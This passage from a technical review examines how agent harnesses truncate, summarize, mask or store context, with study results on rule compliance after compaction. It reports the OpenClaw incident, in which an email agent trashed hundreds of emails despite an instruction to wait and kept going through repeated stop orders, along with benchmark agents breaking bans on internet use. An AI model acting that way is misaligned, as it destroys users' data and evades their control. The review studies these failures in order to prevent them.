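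Most of the GPT violations came after a summary that had left out the broken rule. But these models' summaries nearly always lacked some of the rules, so this is weak evidence that the omission caused the violations. The researchers also looked at what happened after each summary in runs where the agent had not cheated before the first one. All 26 violations were of the ban on internet use. The agents broke it after 23 of 1,309 summaries that lacked the ban (1.8%) and after three of 351 that contained it (0.9%). Again, the difference is in the expected direction but too small to rule out chance.

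Lost instructions account for only some of the violations in the real sessions. Of the 33 violations, 26 involved a constraint that was still in the summary.

### When the rule is still in the transcript

Models can also follow a rule less reliably in a long transcript even when nothing has been removed from it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models investigate a simulated server failure. On the second turn, the model read a file with eight rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against each rule.

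Gamage tested 12 models but recorded results for each rule in only four. These are the percentages of reports without bullet points, from 30 trials at each length:

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60% | 27% | 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 60% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral included the incident number in every report at every length. The evidence is thin for Gamage's general conclusion that models increasingly break prohibitions but keep following requirements. Most of the decline in compliance with prohibitions comes from the ban on bullet points. Apart from Mistral's increasing use of code blocks, the models followed the other four prohibitions at least 87% of the time. Qwen also broke the requirement to end each reply with a marker in more than half of its reports at every length.

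It is also uncertain whether distance from the rule caused the decline. Once a model has used bullet points, its earlier replies serve as examples for later ones. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate this effect from weakening attention to the rule. All eight rules concern formatting, and a model might follow a ban on deleting data more reliably.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness with rules that were closer to real instructions. They used six rules whose violation would be visible in what the agent wrote or did, and let gpt-oss-120b respond freely with tools:

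| What the model received | Responses that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full transcript without the rule | 27.8% |
| Full transcript with the rule in the first user message | 73.4% |
| Summary of that transcript | 31.8% |
| Summary with the rule added at the end | 99.7% |

Summarizing did far more harm than length, because it usually removed the rule. But even with the complete transcript, the model ignored the rule about a quarter of the time. In a multiple-choice version with 15 rules, Qwen3-30B did barely better with the rule in the full transcript (45.7%) than without it (44.5%), though it almost always complied when the rule came last.

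A head-and-tail window would keep an opening rule at the start of a much shorter prompt, so the model might follow it more reliably than in the full transcript. Chen's head-and-tail test could not have detected such an improvement, because its agents already followed the policy every time with the full history.

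## Incidents, bug reports and logs from agents in use

When an agent breaks a rule in ordinary use, investigators often can't tell from the surviving records whether the rule was still in the prompt. In an experiment, researchers know which rule the agent lost because they removed it themselves or checked the summary.

### An email agent that did not wait

The incident that Wang and colleagues recreated happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. On a Mac mini, she was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's email and calendar. According to the Tom's Hardware article *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she told it to check one more inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."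 It began clearing the inbox without asking her.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about the incident and described her screenshots. One of the agent's commands was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its keep list, which the agent called the "nuclear option" in a comment on the command. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer and killed its processes. *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* (Hindustan Times) quotes a later reply in which the agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

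Yue wrote that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her original instruction. Ahmed (2026) gives the same explanation in a Fortune column, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

OpenClaw's compaction summarizes older messages and leaves recent ones intact, according to the February 27 version of *Context Window & Compaction* in its documentation. OpenClaw also has a head-and-tail cut, but it applies only to oversized tool results and leaves a note of the original size, according to the documentation page *session pruning*. That cut could have shortened a long list of emails, but it could not have removed a message from Yue.

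A head-and-tail window over the whole conversation would probably have lost the instruction too. If Yue gave it partway through a session, as Tom's Hardware reports, a small head would have contained her earlier requests instead, and emails from a large inbox would soon have pushed the instruction out of the tail.

### What rests on Yue's diagnosis

The screenshots support Yue's account of what the agent did, but they show the chat, not the prompt that the model received, so her claim that the instruction had disappeared from the prompt is an inference. Tom's Hardware reports that several commenters offered the same explanation, but they were presumably relying only on her posts.

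The diagnosis is plausible because summaries often omit rules of this kind, and the mention of a keep list suggests that the agent still had the sorting job in its context. Another possible explanation, suggested by one user, is that Yue had given the agent standing instructions to be proactive. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replies that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something, and that she had not yet figured this part out. A leftover instruction could have encouraged the agent to act with or without a compaction.

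Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored Yue's orders to stop. These were the newest messages in the conversation, so both a summary and a head-and-tail window should have kept them. They may not have reached the model while its commands were running, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". However, each of her messages contained other words.

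When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply isn't reliable evidence for or against her diagnosis, though it seems to contradict it. Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could have agreed without any earlier record of it.

The summary may also have failed. An early version of OpenClaw's *Compaction*, from when the program was called Clawdbot, describes a "safeguard" mode that summarizes very long histories in chunks. If that fails, the program falls back to a minimal summary and some data about file operations, which would probably omit an instruction like Yue's. It isn't known which version or mode she was using.

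Yue could check her session file to see whether the compaction came before the first deletion and whether the summary contained her instruction. A later version of OpenClaw's *Compaction* says that the full history stays on disk and that the program saves the summary in the session transcript. The published accounts rely on her posts and screenshots rather than the session file.

Incident databases have since recorded the case, but they add no independent evidence. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes both the events and the diagnosis to Yue, says that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, and links to one news report. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) presents the deletion of hundreds of emails as fact, says that the agent ignored Yue's rule, and does not mention compaction. Ahmed reports that by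 March a speaker at Mobile World Congress was saying that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. Anyone counting incidents could mistake these accounts for several sources, although they all go back to one user's posts.

### Faults and limits in the code

Developers' notes on code changes are better evidence of how a program handles text, though they rarely record what happened to users. In April 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in Codex that could leave approval reviews without the recent steps they were supposed to assess, according to a change note in *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)*.

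OpenClaw can lose instructions before a conversation even starts. Users write standing rules in files such as AGENTS.md, which the program adds to the prompt. Clawdbot's *feat: add configurable bootstrap truncation* sets a default limit of 20,000 characters per file. If a file is longer, the program keeps its head and tail, puts a marker between them and logs a warning. A 30,000-character file would therefore be missing roughly its middle third, including any rules written there, in every model call.

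A later change by gumadeiras, *Agent: unify bootstrap truncation warning handling*, documents a command that lists each file's original size next to its size in the prompt, so users can check whether a file lost text without waiting for the agent to break a rule. Neither this note nor the Codex one describes an agent doing harm because text was cut.

### What a single case can't tell us

Yue's case shows that an agent can take an action its user forbade earlier in the session, and that the user may get no warning. OpenClaw's control panel marks each compaction with a divider and the number of tokens saved, according to its current *Compaction* documentation, but Yue was following the agent from a messaging app on her phone.

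We can't estimate from this case how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other sessions lost an instruction without visible harm. Publicly known cases are also unusual. Ahmed says Yue's post got close to 10 million views, and her job was a large part of the story. If an agent forgets a preferred date format, the user may just repeat the instruction, and the failure will rarely make the news.

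### A log that could not answer the question

Even researchers with thousands of recorded tool results cannot always tell whether anything was cut. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared several harnesses on private coding tasks, then tested a size limit in one of them, deepagents, which normally shortens tool results longer than 100,000 bytes. Arjmandi lowered the limit to 30,000 bytes and ran 12 tasks once with each of two models.

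| Model | Earlier cost per run | Change with the lower limit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3.68 | −$0.25 | −$0.70 to +$0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2.13 | +$0.30 | −$0.43 to +$1.13 |

The first version of the paper, in August 2026, concluded that the limit did not explain the harness's costs, because costs and cache use were unchanged. Arjmandi withdrew this conclusion in September. The cache figure was wrong because cached tokens had been counted twice, and the intervals were wide enough to include a moderate saving or a moderate increase. The two sets of runs also took place on different days, with different numbers of tasks running at once.

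The traces also didn't show whether the lower limit had ever taken effect, because they kept only a preview of each tool result, at most 2,000 characters long. Arjmandi inspected 7,989 stored results from the original runs and the test, and none was longer than that. A test log of 3,000 characters, which the new limit would not have cut, and one of 90,000, which it would have, would both appear as 2,000 characters. If every result was shorter than 30,000 bytes, the two settings had the same effect and there was no difference to measure.

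Sehgal and colleagues could count the cuts to tool output in their fault-finding agent because they had both the full output and the text that reached the model. Arjmandi recommends that any test of truncation, summarization or deletion record, for each tool call, the length of the raw output and whether the shortening rule took effect.

### What a log has to contain

Longer previews would not have been enough. A log can store every word the model received and still give no sign of what the harness removed beforehand, unless the harness left a marker. A log of the original conversation has the opposite problem:

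| What the log keeps | What an investigator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A short preview of each tool result | Which tools the agent used, and in what order | How long the results were, and whether the harness cut them |
| The exact prompt for each call | Whether the model had a rule when it acted | What the harness had already removed |
| The original conversation, without the prompts | What the user said and what the agent did | Whether the model still had a particular message |
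| The original conversation and a record of each cut | Which text was missing from each call | Whether the agent would have obeyed a missing rule |

A log should therefore record the original length, the removed text and the time of each cut. The lengths show how often the harness cuts and how much it removes. The removed text shows whether the cut took out a rule or a needed error message. The time shows whether the cut came before the violation. If it came after, it can be ruled out as a cause. In the ProgramBench runs, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 usually broke the rules before its first summary. If the harness summarizes, the log should also include the summary. In a case like Yue's, the log should record both when the user sent each message and when it reached the model.

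Keeping a full copy of every prompt would take a lot of space. The 100-turn session in the first section had a transcript of 105,000 tokens, or about 420 kilobytes at four bytes per token, but its prompts added up to nearly 22 megabytes. A harness can save most of that space by storing the transcript once and listing which messages each call included.

In the gift-card session, the entry for the call after message 39 would list messages 1, 2 and 20 to 39. If the agent then edited the billing module, an investigator could see that message 12, which contained the ban, was missing from the prompt. The transcript would also contain any private material the agent handled, such as emails, so developers would need to limit who can read it.

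Even this log could not prove that the missing rule caused the violation, because agents sometimes break rules that are still in their context. Let $p_1$ be the probability that an agent breaks a rule when it is missing and $p_0$ the probability when it is present. If keeping the rule never makes a violation more likely, then the share of violations without the rule that the rule would have prevented is

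$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

In Wang and colleagues' recreation of Yue's case, the two deletion rates were 37% and 8%, so the second was nearly 80% lower. This is a rough figure for one model, and the lower rate comes from only two deletions in 25 sessions.

Someone investigating an incident could restore the session to just before the violation and run it several times, with and without the missing text. They would need a saved copy of the agent's environment as well as its conversation, because a rerun on Yue's actual inbox would start with hundreds of emails already gone.

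## Tests of ways to keep or recover the middle

A log of each cut can help explain a violation afterwards, but to prevent one, the harness has to keep the relevant record in the prompt or let the agent retrieve it. Several methods do this, but only for some records. Researchers have mostly tested them on coding and web-search tasks in which no user adds instructions midway, so we know more about how they affect task progress than about whether they preserve rules a user adds later.

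### Masking old tool results

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summaries on SWE-bench Verified, using SWE-agent with a limit of 250 turns. With masking, the agent kept its reasoning and commands from every turn but only the ten latest tool results. With summaries, a model condensed 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. Both methods kept the system prompt and the task word for word.

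The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task:

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
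| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Summaries never beat masking by more than one percentage point. The researchers conclude that neither method significantly lowers the solve rate, but in the last row both did, masking by 4 points and summaries by 9.

Summaries cost more than masking in most rows, partly because they made runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries also accounted for up to 7% of the cost.

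Masking halved the cost in four of the five rows, which is surprising because Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that deleting old tool results raised the cost when cached tokens were cheap. Run length may explain part of the difference. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens, of which 840 are tool results (Lindenbauer and colleagues measured a share of about 84%), and a cached token costs a tenth of a new one. Masking changes the text ten turns back at every call, so the provider must reprocess the last ten turns.

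| Turns so far | Full history, cost in new tokens | Masking, cost in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,900 | 10,640 |
| 200 | 20,900 | 13,040 |

By this estimate, masking nearly doubles the price of a call after 50 turns but makes it more than a third cheaper after 200. A few very long runs probably account for much of the average cost, and masking saves the most on those. With the same figures, masking shrinks a 200-turn transcript from 200,000 tokens to about 40,000, but each further turn still adds 160 tokens, so the prompt has no fixed maximum size.

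The right number of results to keep also depends on the harness. On 50 tasks in OpenHands, another coding agent, masking with a window of ten did much worse than in SWE-agent. It matched summaries only after the researchers raised the window to 58. They think this is because OpenHands's history includes failed attempts that SWE-agent removes, so ten turns contain less useful material.

They then combined the two methods on 50 tasks, masking from the start and summarizing only after 43 turns had built up. The combination cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. The solve rate rose by 2.6 percentage points, or about one task. When they reused the original setting of 21 turns, the combination cost more.

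In the gift-card session, masking would keep the ban on the billing module, the condition on the database change and the cancellation of the display, because all three came from user messages. It would also keep the agent's decision and its promise to turn the test back on. The agent would lose the provider's rule about cents unless it had repeated the rule in its own reasoning. The SWE-bench results above don't test the advantage of keeping what the user and agent said.

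### How well summaries support the rest of a task

A summary can preserve any kind of record, but only if the model writing the summary includes it. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent could finish a task after a summary had replaced its history. Its 200 tasks are 79 questions that require many web searches, 96 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, and 25 office tasks from a private collection.

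The researchers had an agent attempt each task three times and kept only the tasks it solved every time. They then took one successful run and stopped it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models summarized the history up to that point in about 10% of its original length, while the system prompt and the task stayed word for word. The same agent then continued three times from each summary, with its files as they were when the run was stopped. Each time, it could take only as many actions as the original run took after that point.

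With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models, the agent finished 68.5% of the tasks. The average was 56.7% and the lowest score was 46.0%. Opus 5's results ranged from 81.2% on programming to 40.0% on office tasks, where Gemini 3.8 Flash led with 56.0%.

These figures don't establish that even the best summaries ruin almost a third of runs that would otherwise succeed. The baseline is 100% because the researchers selected tasks that the agent had solved three times in a row, and a task that it solves 80% of the time has about an even chance of passing that filter. The resumed runs also had a limit on actions set by another run, which the three original runs did not. More than 90% of the failures after a summary happened because the agent ran out of actions, and an agent that resumed with its full history under the same limit might sometimes have failed too. The researchers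 argue that three successes in a row make ordinary variation an unlikely cause, but those successes don't show that the agent always needs the same number of steps.

A more informative comparison is with agents that received no history at all, only the system prompt, the task and the files as the first part of the run had left them. This is a head-and-tail window with an empty tail. The summary figures are averages over the twelve models:

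| Point of the cut | Search, no history | Search, summary | Programming, no history | Programming, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 26.9% | 52.9% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Halfway | 15.4% | 42.6% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters of the way | 7.4% | 34.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

Each figure without history comes from only 26 to 33 tasks, so the small drop in the first row for programming is noise. The contrast between search and programming is much larger. A programming agent's edits are still in the project after the cut, but a search agent's findings exist only in the conversation. The later the cut, the more the search agent has to find again, with fewer actions left. Summaries added 26 to 27 points on search tasks at every stage, but on programming tasks they added nothing before the halfway mark and about 14 points from then on.

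Programming agents did far better without any history here than in the experiment by Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, where one agent solved two of 100 tasks under continual deletion with no tail. These agents lost their history once and then remembered everything they did afterwards. Losing the middle once is evidently much less harmful than losing each new turn as it leaves the window, as happens with a moving head-and-tail cut.

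Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol list what an agent needed to know at each cut, about 28 items per task, and compare the list with the summaries. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. A head-and-tail window also omits items but can't distort them. One common distortion was to present a guess as fact. This appeared in 56.7% of the failures in which the agent stopped early, compared with 46.0% of those in which it ran out of actions. The agent was more likely to repeat finished work when a summary omitted an important fact.

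The benchmark compresses short histories more than ordinary use would. The programming histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens at the cut, and few harnesses would reduce 2,300 tokens to 230. The models were also asked to focus their summaries on tool calls and results, so we can learn little from the scores about instructions that a user gives midway through a conversation.

### Checking a summary before using it

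A harness normally switches to a summary as soon as it is ready, without checking what the summary leaves out. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks the summary against the steps the agent takes while a second process writes it. The agent works from its full history during this time and takes two to four steps on average. A model acting as judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts that these steps relied on and supports the same plan. If the summary fails, the harness repairs it before switching. The harness then adds the new steps to the summary word for word.

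The researchers tested two small open models and set the thresholds low so that summaries were frequent. Each cell gives the lowest and highest success rate over three thresholds:

| Model and task | Unchecked summary | Checked summary | Gain at the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 20.4–23.4% | 29.2–30.8% | 6.4 to 8.8 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B, SWE-bench Verified | 29.6–38.0% | 35.8–40.6% | 2.6 to 6.6 points |
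| Qwen3.5-9B, web search | 52.7–55.3% | 57.3–58.0% | 2.7 to 4.6 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B, web search | 46.7–52.0% | 48.7–53.3% | 1.3 to 3.4 points |

These gains are relative to unchecked summaries, not full histories. Total running time also fell by 11% to 40%, because the agent no longer had to wait for each summary. In a separate test, letting the agent continue without checking the summary saved time but hardly changed accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the check. Much smaller judges preserved most of that gain.

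The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries on SWE-bench, but a run can include many summaries. If a run has five summaries, each with an independent 7% chance of rejection, the chance of at least one rejection is $1 - 0.93^5$, or about 30%. Repairing a summary in that share of runs could plausibly produce the gain of nearly nine points.

The check protects records that the agent uses soon. On SWE-bench, 88% of the summary errors that the researchers traced first showed up within three steps. But a ban on the billing module may not matter for another 30 steps, and until then the agent acts the same whether or not the summary includes it, so the judge would have no reason to notice the omission. A harness could apply the same method to a head-and-tail cut by letting the agent take a few steps with the full history, then restoring any omitted record the agent had used. That check would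 also miss a ban that didn't matter during those steps.

### Letting the agent decide what to remove

A harness that cuts at a fixed length may interrupt a calculation. SelfCompact, the method in the paper by Li and colleagues, instead lets the agent choose when to summarize. The harness regularly prompts the model to decide, using a list of conditions. The model should summarize if it has just finished part of the task, but not if it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. It must support its decision with quotes from the transcript.

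On a web-search benchmark, this raised the accuracy of three open models by 5.3 to 9.2 percentage points compared with no summaries. Across the search tests, it cut the cost per question by 30% to 70%. It also did better than keeping only the last three turns, the tested rule closest to a head-and-tail cut.

On mathematics problems, SelfCompact's largest gain over running without summaries was 18.1 points, but the model wrote about six times as many tokens. Summaries at fixed intervals are a fairer comparison because they used a similar number of tokens. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 47.3% with SelfCompact and 40.1% with fixed intervals. Timing matters because a summary can also do harm. When a smaller model summarized at fixed intervals, its answer changed from wrong to right after 1,486 summaries and from right to wrong after 1,009.

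*CTXAgent* gives the model more control and less guidance. The agent has one tool that replaces a stretch of history with its own summary, and another that replaces single tool results with one-line notes. One paragraph in the system prompt explains when to use them and requires the agent to keep standing instructions and facts stated by the user. The researchers gave seven recent models the same three sessions of 101 to 115 user turns, with and without the tools. The sessions mixed short programming exercises with scientific programming problems whose later steps depended on earlier ones.

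The models used the tools very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 summarized three or four times per session, usually when it had finished an exercise, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never did. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol cut their costs by 16% to 58% across these sessions and a harder set. Their scores fell by only a few percent on these sessions and rose on the harder set. GPT-6 Astra roughly halved its cost but passed 71 of 80 scientific steps instead of 76. Claude Fable 5.1 saved almost nothing, because its cached tokens cost only a fortieth as much as new ones, which left little to gain from removing them. Muse Wonder's sessions cost 20% more.

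The researchers also tested records that existed only in the conversation. A program wrote a random value to a file, asked the agent to print it, deleted the file, and asked for the value up to 90 user turns later. The models recalled these values and facts from the user almost perfectly, with or without the tools. A plain head-and-tail window would have failed on every value that had left the tail.

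The tests also included standing rules, such as ending every reply with a particular line, and six of the seven models followed them in over 99% of replies in the mixed sessions. This is an easier test than a ban on editing one module, because the agent could copy the pattern from its earlier replies even if its summary had dropped the rule. The tools' instructions also required the agent to preserve such rules.

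The savings depended on both the model and the alternative. With Opus 5.5, the agent cost 34% less than Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, at its cheapest tested setting. With GPT-6.1 Sol on one session of 212 user turns, it cost $26.29, compared with $12.14 for OpenAI's Codex, because Sol wrote five times as many output tokens. Each setting had only three sessions, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

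### Pinning small records

Pinning keeps selected records in the prompt wherever they fall in the transcript. The harness sends the head, then the pinned records in their original order, then the tail. It can choose the records without a model by following a simple rule, such as pinning everything the user writes. According to *CTXAgent*, Codex similarly keeps the most recent user messages, up to a token limit, when it summarizes. Older messages beyond that limit can still disappear.

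In the gift-card session, this would save the ban, the condition on the database change, the refusal of the library and the cancellation of the display. At 100 tokens each, these messages would add 400 tokens to the prompt. They need to stay in order so that the cancellation comes after the original request. Pinning only some messages can recreate the problem of the outdated request, for example if the harness pins a ban but not the later message that lifts it.

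Approvals need more care. If the agent asks "May I change the customer table?" and the user answers "Yes, but only in the test database", the harness has to pin the question with the answer. If the user refuses by clicking a button, there may be no user message to pin, so the harness has to record which action the user blocked. The agent's promise to turn the test back on would remain unprotected unless the agent can pin records itself.

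With a limited budget, a harness should favor records that are small and likely to matter. In the notation used earlier, $p_i$ is the probability that the agent needs record $i$ and $s(x_i)$ is its size. If the records are small compared with the budget, pinning them in order of

$$\frac{p_i}{s(x_i)}$$

gives close to the lowest possible error. A ban of ten tokens with a 20% chance of mattering scores 0.02. A test log of 12,000 tokens with a 50% chance scores about 0.00004, so the ban is nearly 500 times as good a use of the space.

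Ying et al. and Wang et al. both found that agents followed rules far more often when the shortened prompt still contained them, which supports pinning rules. Pinning does less for progress on the task. Always keeping the plan in context did not help Mehta and Datta's agent.

*Protocol-Preserving Context Trimming for Agentic Workflows* (Gaggar, 2026) proposes a broader version that protects identifiers, permissions, unfinished commitments and the results of past actions as well as rules. The paper reports much higher success rates for this method than for summaries or keeping recent messages. It describes runs with agents but does not name a model or give the number of tasks or runs, and the data are available only on request. It is unclear whether the figures came from real agents or a simulation, so they can't count as evidence that the method works. The protected version also depended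 on people marking the critical records in advance, which a harness could not rely on in ordinary use.

### Storing the middle where the agent can find it

A harness can instead remove the middle from the prompt and save it in a file or database that the agent can search. *How We Solved Context Management in Agents* (DeLucia, 2026) describes such a system in Alyx, an agent from Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications. DeLucia is Arize's head of product, so this is a vendor's account of its own agent.

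Arize originally kept only the first 100 characters of long content. Its agent, Alyx, could then list a user's most common inputs, but could not identify "input B" when the user asked for more about it. Summaries did not keep important details consistently enough. The current version keeps the first and last 100 characters and stores the middle in a database. A tool lists each stored record's identifier, its place in the conversation and a short preview, and Alyx can then request the full text.

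With only 200 characters left in view, the agent depends almost entirely on the stored copy. Alyx would see less than half a percent of a 12,000-token test log, which has about 48,000 characters. A short instruction may be safer. If a harness applies this limit to each message separately, the 31-character instruction "do not touch the billing module" stays whole.

DeLucia reports that the method worked well enough for the team to leave it unchanged for several months, but gives no success rate. The team tests for forgetting by loading a ten-turn conversation and checking the agent's answer in the eleventh turn. It had no direct measure of whether the method kept the right text, and was still looking for a better way to choose what to keep.

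Recall works only if the agent realizes that something is missing, decides to look for it and finds the right record. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the agent recovers about a third of what it needs. Agents don't always take the second step. The models tested by Fan and colleagues seldom used their retrieval tool, though agents in other sessions often narrowed a query when a truncation marker included instructions for doing so.

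The first step is the hardest when an agent has forgotten a ban, so a harness could run the search itself, for instance by checking the stored user messages for a file's name before each edit. This would find "billing" in message 12 but miss a ban that referred to the file in other words.

The table lists the test results. The comparisons differ from cell to cell, so readers can't use the numbers to rank the methods. An empty cell means none of these studies tested that combination.

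| Method | Coding history | Facts found by searching | Rules from the user | The agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | −4.0 to +2.8 points against full history | | | |
| Summary | −9.0 to +3.2 points against full history | +26 to +27 points against no history | 81% survived a summary in real sessions | |
| Checked summary | +2.6 to +8.8 points against unchecked summaries | +1.3 to +4.6 points against unchecked summaries | | |
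| Agent's own editing | GPT-6 Astra passed 71 steps instead of 76; several others changed little | +5.3 to +9.2 points against no summaries | Six of seven models obeyed in over 99% of replies | |
| Pinning | | | 99.7% compliance, against 31.8% with a summary alone | 31 successes instead of 33 in 150 runs |
| Storage with recall | −0.36 points against stubs alone | | | |
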